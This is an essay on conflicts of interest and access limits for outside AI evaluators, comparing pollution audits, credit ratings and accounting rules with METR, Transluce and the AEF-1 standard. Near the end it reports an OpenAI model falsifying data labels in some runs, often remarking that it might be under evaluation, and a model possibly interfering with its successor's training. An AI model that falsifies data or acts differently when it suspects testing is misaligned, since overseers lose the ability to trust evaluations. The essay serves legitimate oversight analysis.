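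About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the result. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

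The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They also had the most reason to fear penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit.

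The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. There weren't enough plants to split into several groups and get clear results for each part. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old rules, just when pay for accuracy began. This timing suggests the bonus mattered, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

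Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business, even with some checks. Random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Someone who copied only the central fund couldn't count on Gujarat's results.

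The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants still pay for audits, but at a fixed cost. The experiment tested payment from a central pool, so it doesn't directly show how well this version works. However, a plant that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has lost most of its power to reward a favorable report.

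### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The big American agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In the four years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

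Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with high expected fees or low credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain. In a 2011 summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

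Higher ratings aren't always less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switch and reaches a more favourable conclusion. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information, since an agency with a contract may learn things from the issuer that an outsider wouldn't. AI evaluators who work with a developer's cooperation could likewise learn things that outsiders might not.

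Later comparisons of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies have had mixed results. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to spot default risk than Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, and ranked borrowers less accurately. But *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found no consistent advantage for either model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

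Part of the explanation may be that the agencies changed. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis found in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* that investor-paid agencies' tendency to act before issuer-paid ones weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006. These studies also compare whole companies, which differ in methods and staff as well as in who pays them. A good issuer-paid agency can therefore outperform a mediocre investor-paid one even if being paid by issuers makes its ratings somewhat worse.

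Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, avoided this problem by studying how the same agency treated the same borrower over time. They used loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney, for example, took out a $2.25 billion credit line in 2005. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have raised its interest by as much as $225,000 a year. These increases are fixed when the loan begins, so they shouldn't affect an agency's later opinion of whether the borrower has become riskier.

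When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, rating agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to downgrade a client in any quarter, about a quarter below the usual rate. They were more reluctant to downgrade clients who were likely to be more profitable. The effect also appeared after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their troubles. Better private information doesn't easily explain this pattern, so it is the strongest evidence here that agencies favor paying clients.

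The effect stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016. S&P and Moody's each settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings and renewed their commitment to quality, but Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the effect weakened afterward. The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the bias, because they charged higher interest where a downgrade would cost more. The funds that later bought the loans asked for much less compensation for it. If AI ratings have a similar bias, specialists may learn to adjust for it while ordinary readers trust the grades as published.

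Charging investors doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. An investor who already owns a bond can lose money when its rating falls. American regulators raised the possibility of conflicts at investor-paid agencies in 2013, when they sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in a registration application, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

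### Bias that auditors don't notice

False pollution readings are usually deliberate. Financial auditors more often have to judge whether a doubtful accounting choice is acceptable, and they can get this wrong while trying to be fair. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested this.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and the others 21%. The difference is modest, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they valued the items. But no real client or money was involved, and the participants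 had good reason to be careful, because the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm ruined by its audit of Enron.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters their own estimates of the company's value, and earned a bonus for coming close to the estimate of a panel of experts. The experts had said $14 million. The sellers' advisers said $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

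The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought their figures were about $0.9 million too high, and buyers' advisers thought theirs were about $0.1 million too low. Together, these estimates explain only $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. The form of payment, whether a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or the chance of future business, had no clear effect. In the third experiment every adviser got a flat fee, and the two sides still differed by about $5 million. Getting to know the client made no significant difference.

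These experiments were small and short, and most of the participants weren't professionals, but they suggest that flat fees are less protective than one might hope. A person may favour a client because they are on the client's side, even when they gain nothing by it. The Gujarat results are consistent with this. Random assignment there made the auditor much less the plant's own agent, and the repeat checks compared each reading with a fact. The advisers in the experiments had only an expert opinion to match, which they didn't see before answering.

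The second experiment also shows bias in both directions, with estimates that were too high from the sellers' advisers and too low from the buyers' advisers. If the same holds for AI, having assessors paid by people who fear AI rather than by developers could replace lenient assessors with harsh ones.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how small lapses can grow. An auditor lets through a borderline practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. After a few years the auditor may be helping to hide a fraud, which they would have refused to do at the start. Moore and colleagues call this process "moral seduction". Their account is plausible, but it does not measure how often auditors go wrong.

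At hearings in 2000, accounting lobbyists gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a common defence, that nobody had found a single audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues reply that proving this for one audit is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer. Bias in a single AI evaluation is similarly hard to prove, so critics' failure to find a wrong result is only weak evidence that the evaluator is unbiased, though it isn't evidence of bias either.

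### The rules after Enron

By 1999 the major American accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue, and 70% of their profits, from services other than auditing. An auditor who upset a client could lose much more than the audit fee. In 2000 the SEC proposed banning several of these services for audit clients. The firms lobbied against the ban, members of Congress pressured the SEC, and the final rule mostly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Enron and WorldCom then collapsed in accounting scandals, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

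The act bars auditors from selling many other services, including some consulting, to the companies they audit. It also bars the partner in charge of an audit from staying with the same client for more than five years. It created a public board that sets auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can punish them.

In 2006, Moore and colleagues thought the act did more for the appearance of independence than for actual independence. Companies still hired and paid their auditors. The ban left out tax services, and the board could grant exemptions case by case. The partner had to change but the accounting firm didn't, so a new partner could take over a client that the firm still wanted to keep. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of mandatory rotation of firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't adopt it.

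This criticism is partly fair, but it gives the board too little credit. Auditors who expect an outsider to inspect their work have a reason to do it properly, and the repeat checks in Gujarat were meant to help in the same way. The scandals made the case for banning consulting seem more certain than it was. Some studies before 2006 found that high consulting fees biased audits, but others disputed this.

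### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat reform relied on measurements that a second person could check by sampling the same chimney ten days later and comparing numbers. Some of an AI evaluator's work can be checked in a similar way. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, or confirm that a company published the report it promised. Such checks could catch an evaluator who skipped tests or changed results, as long as the company kept the old version available.

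Much of an AI evaluator's work is making judgements, such as whether the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. An engineer can't check such a judgement by visiting a fortnight later and taking a measurement. A second evaluator can give another opinion, but if the two disagree, nobody knows which was biased. The work is therefore more like the doubtful accounting cases, where a person's role can influence their answer without their noticing, than like sampling smoke. Paying for accuracy would also be hard to copy, because a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator would reward guessing what that evaluator will probably say.

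Financial auditors usually approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared. Moore and colleagues suggested that this is a weakness, because people accept someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. An AI evaluator who reviews a company's own risk report is in a similar position. But when Moore and colleagues asked half the auditors in the 2010 experiment to work out their own answer before judging the company's, they found no significant difference. Asking evaluators to write down their own view first might still be sensible, but it may not reduce bias much.

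Gujarat also had far more plants and auditors than there are frontier AI developers and qualified evaluators. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part. With so few AI developers and evaluators, a lottery would often send the same evaluator back to the same company. The Gujarat auditors did fairly standard work, whereas AI evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes a lot of work, but longer assignments also give auditors more time to become loyal to the client.

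Accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator penalized the worst offenders. Without penalties, an honest evaluator of an AI company would still give the public better information, but there is less reason to expect the company to change.

Some people hope that reputation will keep evaluators honest, since an evaluator who approves dangerous models should eventually lose everyone's trust. This works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose that models approved by a careful evaluator have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and models approved by a careless one have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful evaluator has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times) and the careless one an 82% chance. Someone who began with no idea which kind of evaluator they were dealing with would, after ten clean years, be only 53% confident that it was the careful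 one:

0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.817) ≈ 0.53

The same error rates would show up much sooner at a credit rating agency. If it rated 1,000 similar bonds, about 20 would default in the first year instead of 10. Yet the agencies kept favouring their clients even though people could judge them by defaults. AI evaluators can build some record on smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which are more common than catastrophes. But nobody has been able to test whether the evaluators who foresee small failures are also good at foreseeing very large ones, so we don't know how much to rely on that record.

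## What ties AI evaluators to the companies they assess, and do disclosure rules catch them?

No AI evaluator has a long enough record to prove its judgement, so readers deciding whether to trust one have to look at its ties to the companies. Those ties matter more now that Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so somebody has to decide who counts as independent.

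In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. By October Anthropic was working with METR, with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's test is sensible, but it can miss other strong interests in a company. One of the evaluator's staff may be hoping for a job there, or one of its donors may own shares in the company.

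### Free tokens and paid work

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it was once open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge customers by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell. Gyges thinks METR could resell them for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would.

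The objection holds for free tokens that a company gives METR to test the company's own models. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so these tokens are closer to access than to payment. Free tokens for METR's other research and engineering are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to raise money from donors to pay for them. If METR published the market value of the tokens it used for each purpose, readers could see how large the subsidy is.

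Other evaluators are willing to sell their services. Curi reported that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, and in 2025 it received no money directly from developers as organisations.

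Anthropic employees supplied 32% of Transluce's revenue that year and OpenAI employees another 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Employees of private AI companies often have much of their wealth in company shares, so these donors could gain or lose money from what Transluce publishes.

The share of Transluce's income from people with a financial interest in AI developers may be higher than 38%. The policy defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer when they made the gift, so a person who left Anthropic in January with a large shareholding and donated in February wouldn't count. Still, Transluce deserves credit for publishing percentages at all. METR's website names its donors but doesn't give amounts.

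### Donors, investors and effective altruism

Much of the criticism of METR concerns money that reaches it indirectly. According to Gyges, the main funder of non-profit work on AI is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. METR seems to have mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

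Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees once held prominent roles at Coefficient Giving.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman found similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation and research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them part of the effective altruism movement. These charities help start evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, held a fellowship at a Georgetown research centre with effective altruist funding, and worked at the grantmaker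 Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a forum member. Bak-Coleman allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Bak-Coleman then asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, or sold tobacco. The comparison shows why the ties look bad, since few people would trust an oil inspector whose donors held oil shares. It is less convincing about actual influence. A tobacco company that sets up a research foundation controls the money, whereas Anthropic doesn't control Coefficient Giving, and the RAND grant passed through two organisations before reaching METR. METR also has donors well outside this circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation.

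Critics of evaluators' links to effective altruism often have one of two worries. Some think evaluators will be lenient because they have friends at Anthropic and donors who own its shares. Others think evaluators will be alarmist because the movement worries about AI catastrophe. This second worry is about evaluators' outlook rather than money.

### Marriages, friendships and job talks

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, so he wasn't on the board while the investigator was examining OpenAI. But board appointments usually take time to arrange, so it also matters when discussions about his appointment began.

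Staff also move between evaluators and AI companies. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. In one of its reports, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that METR would have to do the same under accountants' rules.

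The most awkward case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

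METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Much of the assessment rested on judgement. METR guessed, for instance, that about 80% of the recent acceleration was due to AI, and called this substantially uncertain. In a team that small, one person's view could have shifted such a guess. It is hard to say whether a job-seeker would have wanted to raise or lower it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress, but the same news would alarm people who want the industry to slow down. Readers know about the tie but still can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. They can't recheck it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

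Such situations will come up again. METR and the developers recruit the same researchers, and the developers can pay far more, so many METR staff could leave for a large raise at any time. An evaluator can't ask its staff to promise never to work in the industry, but it can ask them to report when they start talking to a company about a job.

### The rules evaluators have written for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on December 4, 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, so some of the organisations that follow the standard also helped write it. This overlap is common among professions, but it is a reason to read the rules closely.

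AEF-1 has three main requirements on independence:

- *Control.* The company whose system is under assessment must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- *A conflict policy.* The evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest that covers its independent evaluations.
- *Disclosure.* The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist goes with this. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Another item covers equity, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator.

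The standard allows developers to pay evaluators. Transluce's policy, written to be consistent with AEF-1, permits paid evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms for embedded evaluators. Under those terms, frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. Whether Accenture meets these terms at Anthropic depends on how much other work the two companies do together.

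Bak-Coleman quotes a more general test from METR's conflict policy. METR writes down the full details of any conflict of interest among staff on an assessment, and how those people contributed. It then asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the result materially less if all of this were published. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

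This test can cover any tie, including ones nobody thought to put on a checklist. But METR decides what the reasonable person would think, and people who share an office building with developers' staff may find such ties more ordinary than an outsider would. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network of evaluators and clearly expects that trust would fall. METR could settle some of this by showing its write-ups to people outside the field and asking what they think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would serve the same purpose.

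Transluce's more specific policy requires staff, board members and some contractors to report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. Transluce can then remove them from the work or give it extra scrutiny. It always removes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant. When it publishes, it discloses funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, and the employees of either.

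*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends writing protections for independence into the agreement that gives an evaluator access. A contract is firmer than a published policy, but the other party would be the developer, which has little reason to complain that its evaluator is too friendly.

### Five objections to AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, opening with an invented example. A brother and sister found an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is assessing his sister's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if he is critical. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

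The word "specific" matters because an evaluator in this position would plainly break the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the standard leaves evaluators to work out that this duty applies, when a direct question would leave less room for honest or self-serving mistakes.

**Recent and future employment.** The checklist question covers only people who work for a developer "simultaneously", so it misses someone who left last month or has an offer to start next month. METR could truthfully answer "No" for the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. Readers learned of the talks because METR disclosed them elsewhere in the report.

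Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, wrote about the move in September 2025, and was credited for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The report covered OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, handle mental health. This case raises a further problem, because people may find it hard to criticise a product whose safety they once helped assess.

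Scientific and medical journals deal with past ties by setting a look-back period. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Bak-Coleman also cites the medical journal *JAMA*, and says that every conflict policy he has read has some rule about recent ties. The *PNAS* rule would have covered both Cunningham and Hewitt.

Bak-Coleman is right about this gap, and the forum could close it with one more question. Four years would be a long period in AI. A rule reaching back four years from December 2026 would start just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would cover almost everyone who has worked at a developer since the industry took its present form. Barring those people from taking part could exclude much of the field, but a disclosure rule would only require each of them to write a line or two. A backward-looking rule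 would still miss job talks, which need their own question.

AEF-1 forbids control by the company under assessment, but that clause doesn't mention the company's rivals. In theory, OpenAI and Anthropic could control each other's evaluators. The standard does cover staff who work for competitors and equity that they hold. The forum's later letter is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company.

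Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still do the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

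A developer that invests in a rival's assessor might want a harsh report on the rival, or to learn how the rival's systems work. OpenAI has good reason to guard against both, and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was public before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. A developer will usually object to an assessor who might be unfair to it, but nobody inside the company has the same motive to object to one who might be too lenient. Competitors' stakes are therefore less worrying than most of the other ties, unless two rivals each have influence over the other's assessor and both expect lenient treatment.

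The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a useful rule for the people who write their medical guidelines. Anyone with a tie to a company whose drug or device competes with one in the guideline may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, Goodfire's engineers could examine OpenAI's models while assessors with no stake in an OpenAI rival write the conclusions.

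Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about personal relationships. AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, but in the invented example the shares belong to a sister and the money comes from a father. Its employment question covers only the evaluation staff, so an evaluator whose spouse ran a developer's safety team could answer "No".

Transluce's stricter policy has a similar gap. It counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, so a Transluce employee who sat on the foundation's board would presumably have to step aside. If the employee's spouse sat on the board, the automatic rule would apply only if the seat gave the couple a significant financial interest, and otherwise Transluce would decide case by case. Adding a spouse's job or board seat to the automatic rule would be simple. Friendship is harder to cover because how close a friend has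 to be can't be defined on a form, so METR's general test probably handles it better than a checklist could.

**Future access.** An evaluator who wants a company to grant access again has a reason to soften criticism of that company. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, and that seems correct. Every evaluator who needs a company's permission has the same incentive, so disclosing it does not help readers distinguish one evaluator from another. The remedy has to come from the terms of access, which vary a good deal. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their METR review altogether, though it made no redactions.

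**Donors' holdings.** AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. METR's list of names and Transluce's percentages help, but neither shows which donors hold shares in which developers. Evaluators could require every large donor to tell them about such stakes before they accept a gift. They would need to exclude diversified funds, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google and Microsoft. Bak-Coleman expects to hear that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a donor no longer gains personally when the shares rise, but the charity has more to give away, and the evaluator may hope to receive some of it.

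### The case for tolerating close ties

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true. According to Gyges, METR has about 35 employees. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at Anthropic might leave it unable to assess Anthropic. Someone who has trained a large model knows where problems tend to go unnoticed and which reassuring answers to distrust.

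These are arguments against making people step aside, not against disclosure, which doesn't shrink the pool of experts. A former employee's knowledge can also be useful without that person having the final word. They could explain the company's systems to the team and suggest what to test, while colleagues without the tie decided what the results meant.

Supporters of disclosure also say that it lets readers judge how much to discount a report. This works fairly well when the direction of the bias is obvious and the reader is an expert. It worked less well with the credit ratings that Herpfer and Maturana studied, where the banks that made the loans charged extra for a likely bias but later buyers mostly didn't. Most people who hear about an AI evaluation will hear only one number or sentence from it and never see the disclosures. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that evaluators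 themselves may not know how far a tie has influenced them, which makes it hard for them to warn readers.

### Disclosure or recusal

Recusal means stepping aside from work that poses a conflict of interest. It makes most sense when a tie is personal, current and valuable, because readers can't easily correct for such a tie and the evaluator can usually assign someone else. Disclosure is enough for weaker or older ties, and for ties so common that recusal would leave nobody to do the work. The table applies this to the ties above.

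| Tie | Does a specific AEF-1 item cover it? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator works for the developer | Yes | Recusal |
| Evaluator is in job talks with the developer | No | Recusal once talks begin |
| Evaluator left the developer in the past four years | No | Disclosure; recusal if they still hold shares or would be judging their own work |
| Spouse owns shares in the developer | Yes | Recusal |
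| Spouse has a senior job or board seat there | No | Recusal |
| Friends or former colleagues work there | No | Disclosure; recusal for very close ties |
| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | Yes, for disclosure | Disclosure of a small passive stake; no assessment if the rival has control |
| Large donors own shares in the developer | No | Disclosure of the donors' names, shares of funding and holdings |

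Job talks are the clearest case for a stricter rule, because they are voluntary and the evaluator knows when they begin. METR could have moved the person to other work or asked them to postpone the talks until the assessment was finished. Either might have been inconvenient in an eleven-week project with so few people, especially if the talks began near the end. But with a firm rule, staff would have known the consequences in advance, and METR would not have had to defend a report that may have been fair.

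Recusal can't solve a conflict that affects a whole organisation. If a third of an evaluator's income comes from one company's employees, replacing one team member with another doesn't remove the conflict. The evaluator could limit how much it accepts from any one company's employees, as METR has done by refusing their donations. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that developers use several evaluators with different viewpoints and expertise, and let them publish their disagreements. That would help with conflicts of interest only if the evaluators also had different ties, and Bak-Coleman's map of the forum suggests that many of the current candidates have the same ones.

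## Can an evaluator who needs the company's permission to look still report freely?

An evaluator with no shares in a company, no friends there and no wish to work there might still hesitate to publish a harsh report, because the company decides whether to give it access again. Raters who use public documents don't have this worry, but they have to trust most of what companies publish.

Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test and don't show whether a company softened or held back a bad result. An evaluator inside the company could check both, but only on terms the company accepts.

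### What companies ask for in return for access

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, which then housed the team that became METR, tested early versions for risky abilities. Some people took METR for an auditor, so it published a correction saying it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. A non-disclosure agreement covered all the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release. The testers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further, which can bring out hidden abilities), and they never saw the final version.

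METR called these projects informal pilots or research collaborations. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company's support for "independent evaluations" began with the same model. Both descriptions may be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would not learn that the evaluators couldn't have warned the public about a bad result.

Secrecy of this kind can mislead people even when every published report is true. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious problem in 20, and the companies block all 20 of those reports. The public sees 80 clean reports and may conclude that serious problems almost never happen. If each evaluator could at least announce that a company had blocked its report, readers would also see 20 notices and know that the 80 reports weren't a fair sample. They still wouldn't know what was wrong with the other 20 models, or whether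 anything was, since a company might block a report to protect a trade secret.

METR's more recent agreements partly protect its freedom to report. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended heavily on what was missing. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

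Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable in a report about how fast a company is improving its models, and people who worry about an AI race should take it seriously. METR also says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely. But so much of the evidence is redacted that readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

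Some limits on reporting come from evaluators' own rules, which help them win access. As of February 2026, METR's confidentiality policy told staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, though they could make specific comparisons, such as saying that one company's model did better than another's on a set of tasks. The policy also warned them against confirming that METR didn't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it did have access to. These rules make sense, since a developer has good reason not to lend an unreleased model to people who might talk about it. But they also mean that if a company turns METR away, nobody else will hear about it unless METR makes an official statement.

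Companies also decide how much time evaluators get. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra model and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But 41–51% of Astra's samples contained a remark that the model might be under evaluation. Given this awareness and the short access period, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. To OpenAI's credit, Apollo was free to publish that conclusion, but a less careful evaluator might have reported only the 0.17%.

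Even with more time, evaluators would still hope to be invited back. Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* describes them as subordinates who depend on companies for access and help with the companies' public relations.

METR's experience in 2026 suggests that Alfour is too pessimistic about dependence on access. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report on this embarrassing episode in late August. OpenAI still signed METR up for more work in November. However, OpenAI had already admitted to the break-in, and dropping METR while the press was watching would have looked terrible. An evaluator who finds something nobody else knows about is in a weaker position, and the public wouldn't know if some evaluators in that position had kept quiet.

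### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to solve the problems of time and of testing only what the company hands over. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model could also do damage inside the company long before any customer used it, for example by interfering with its successor's training. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place its models run, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal a gap in them.

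The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five conditions for making such evaluations credible:

- *Independence.* Evaluators keep full editorial control and deal with their conflicts of interest.
- *Different viewpoints.* Companies host several evaluators and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- *Transparency.* Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. Evaluators can publish both findings and evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
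- *Protection from retaliation.* Companies don't punish evaluators, in court or otherwise, for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after a bad report.
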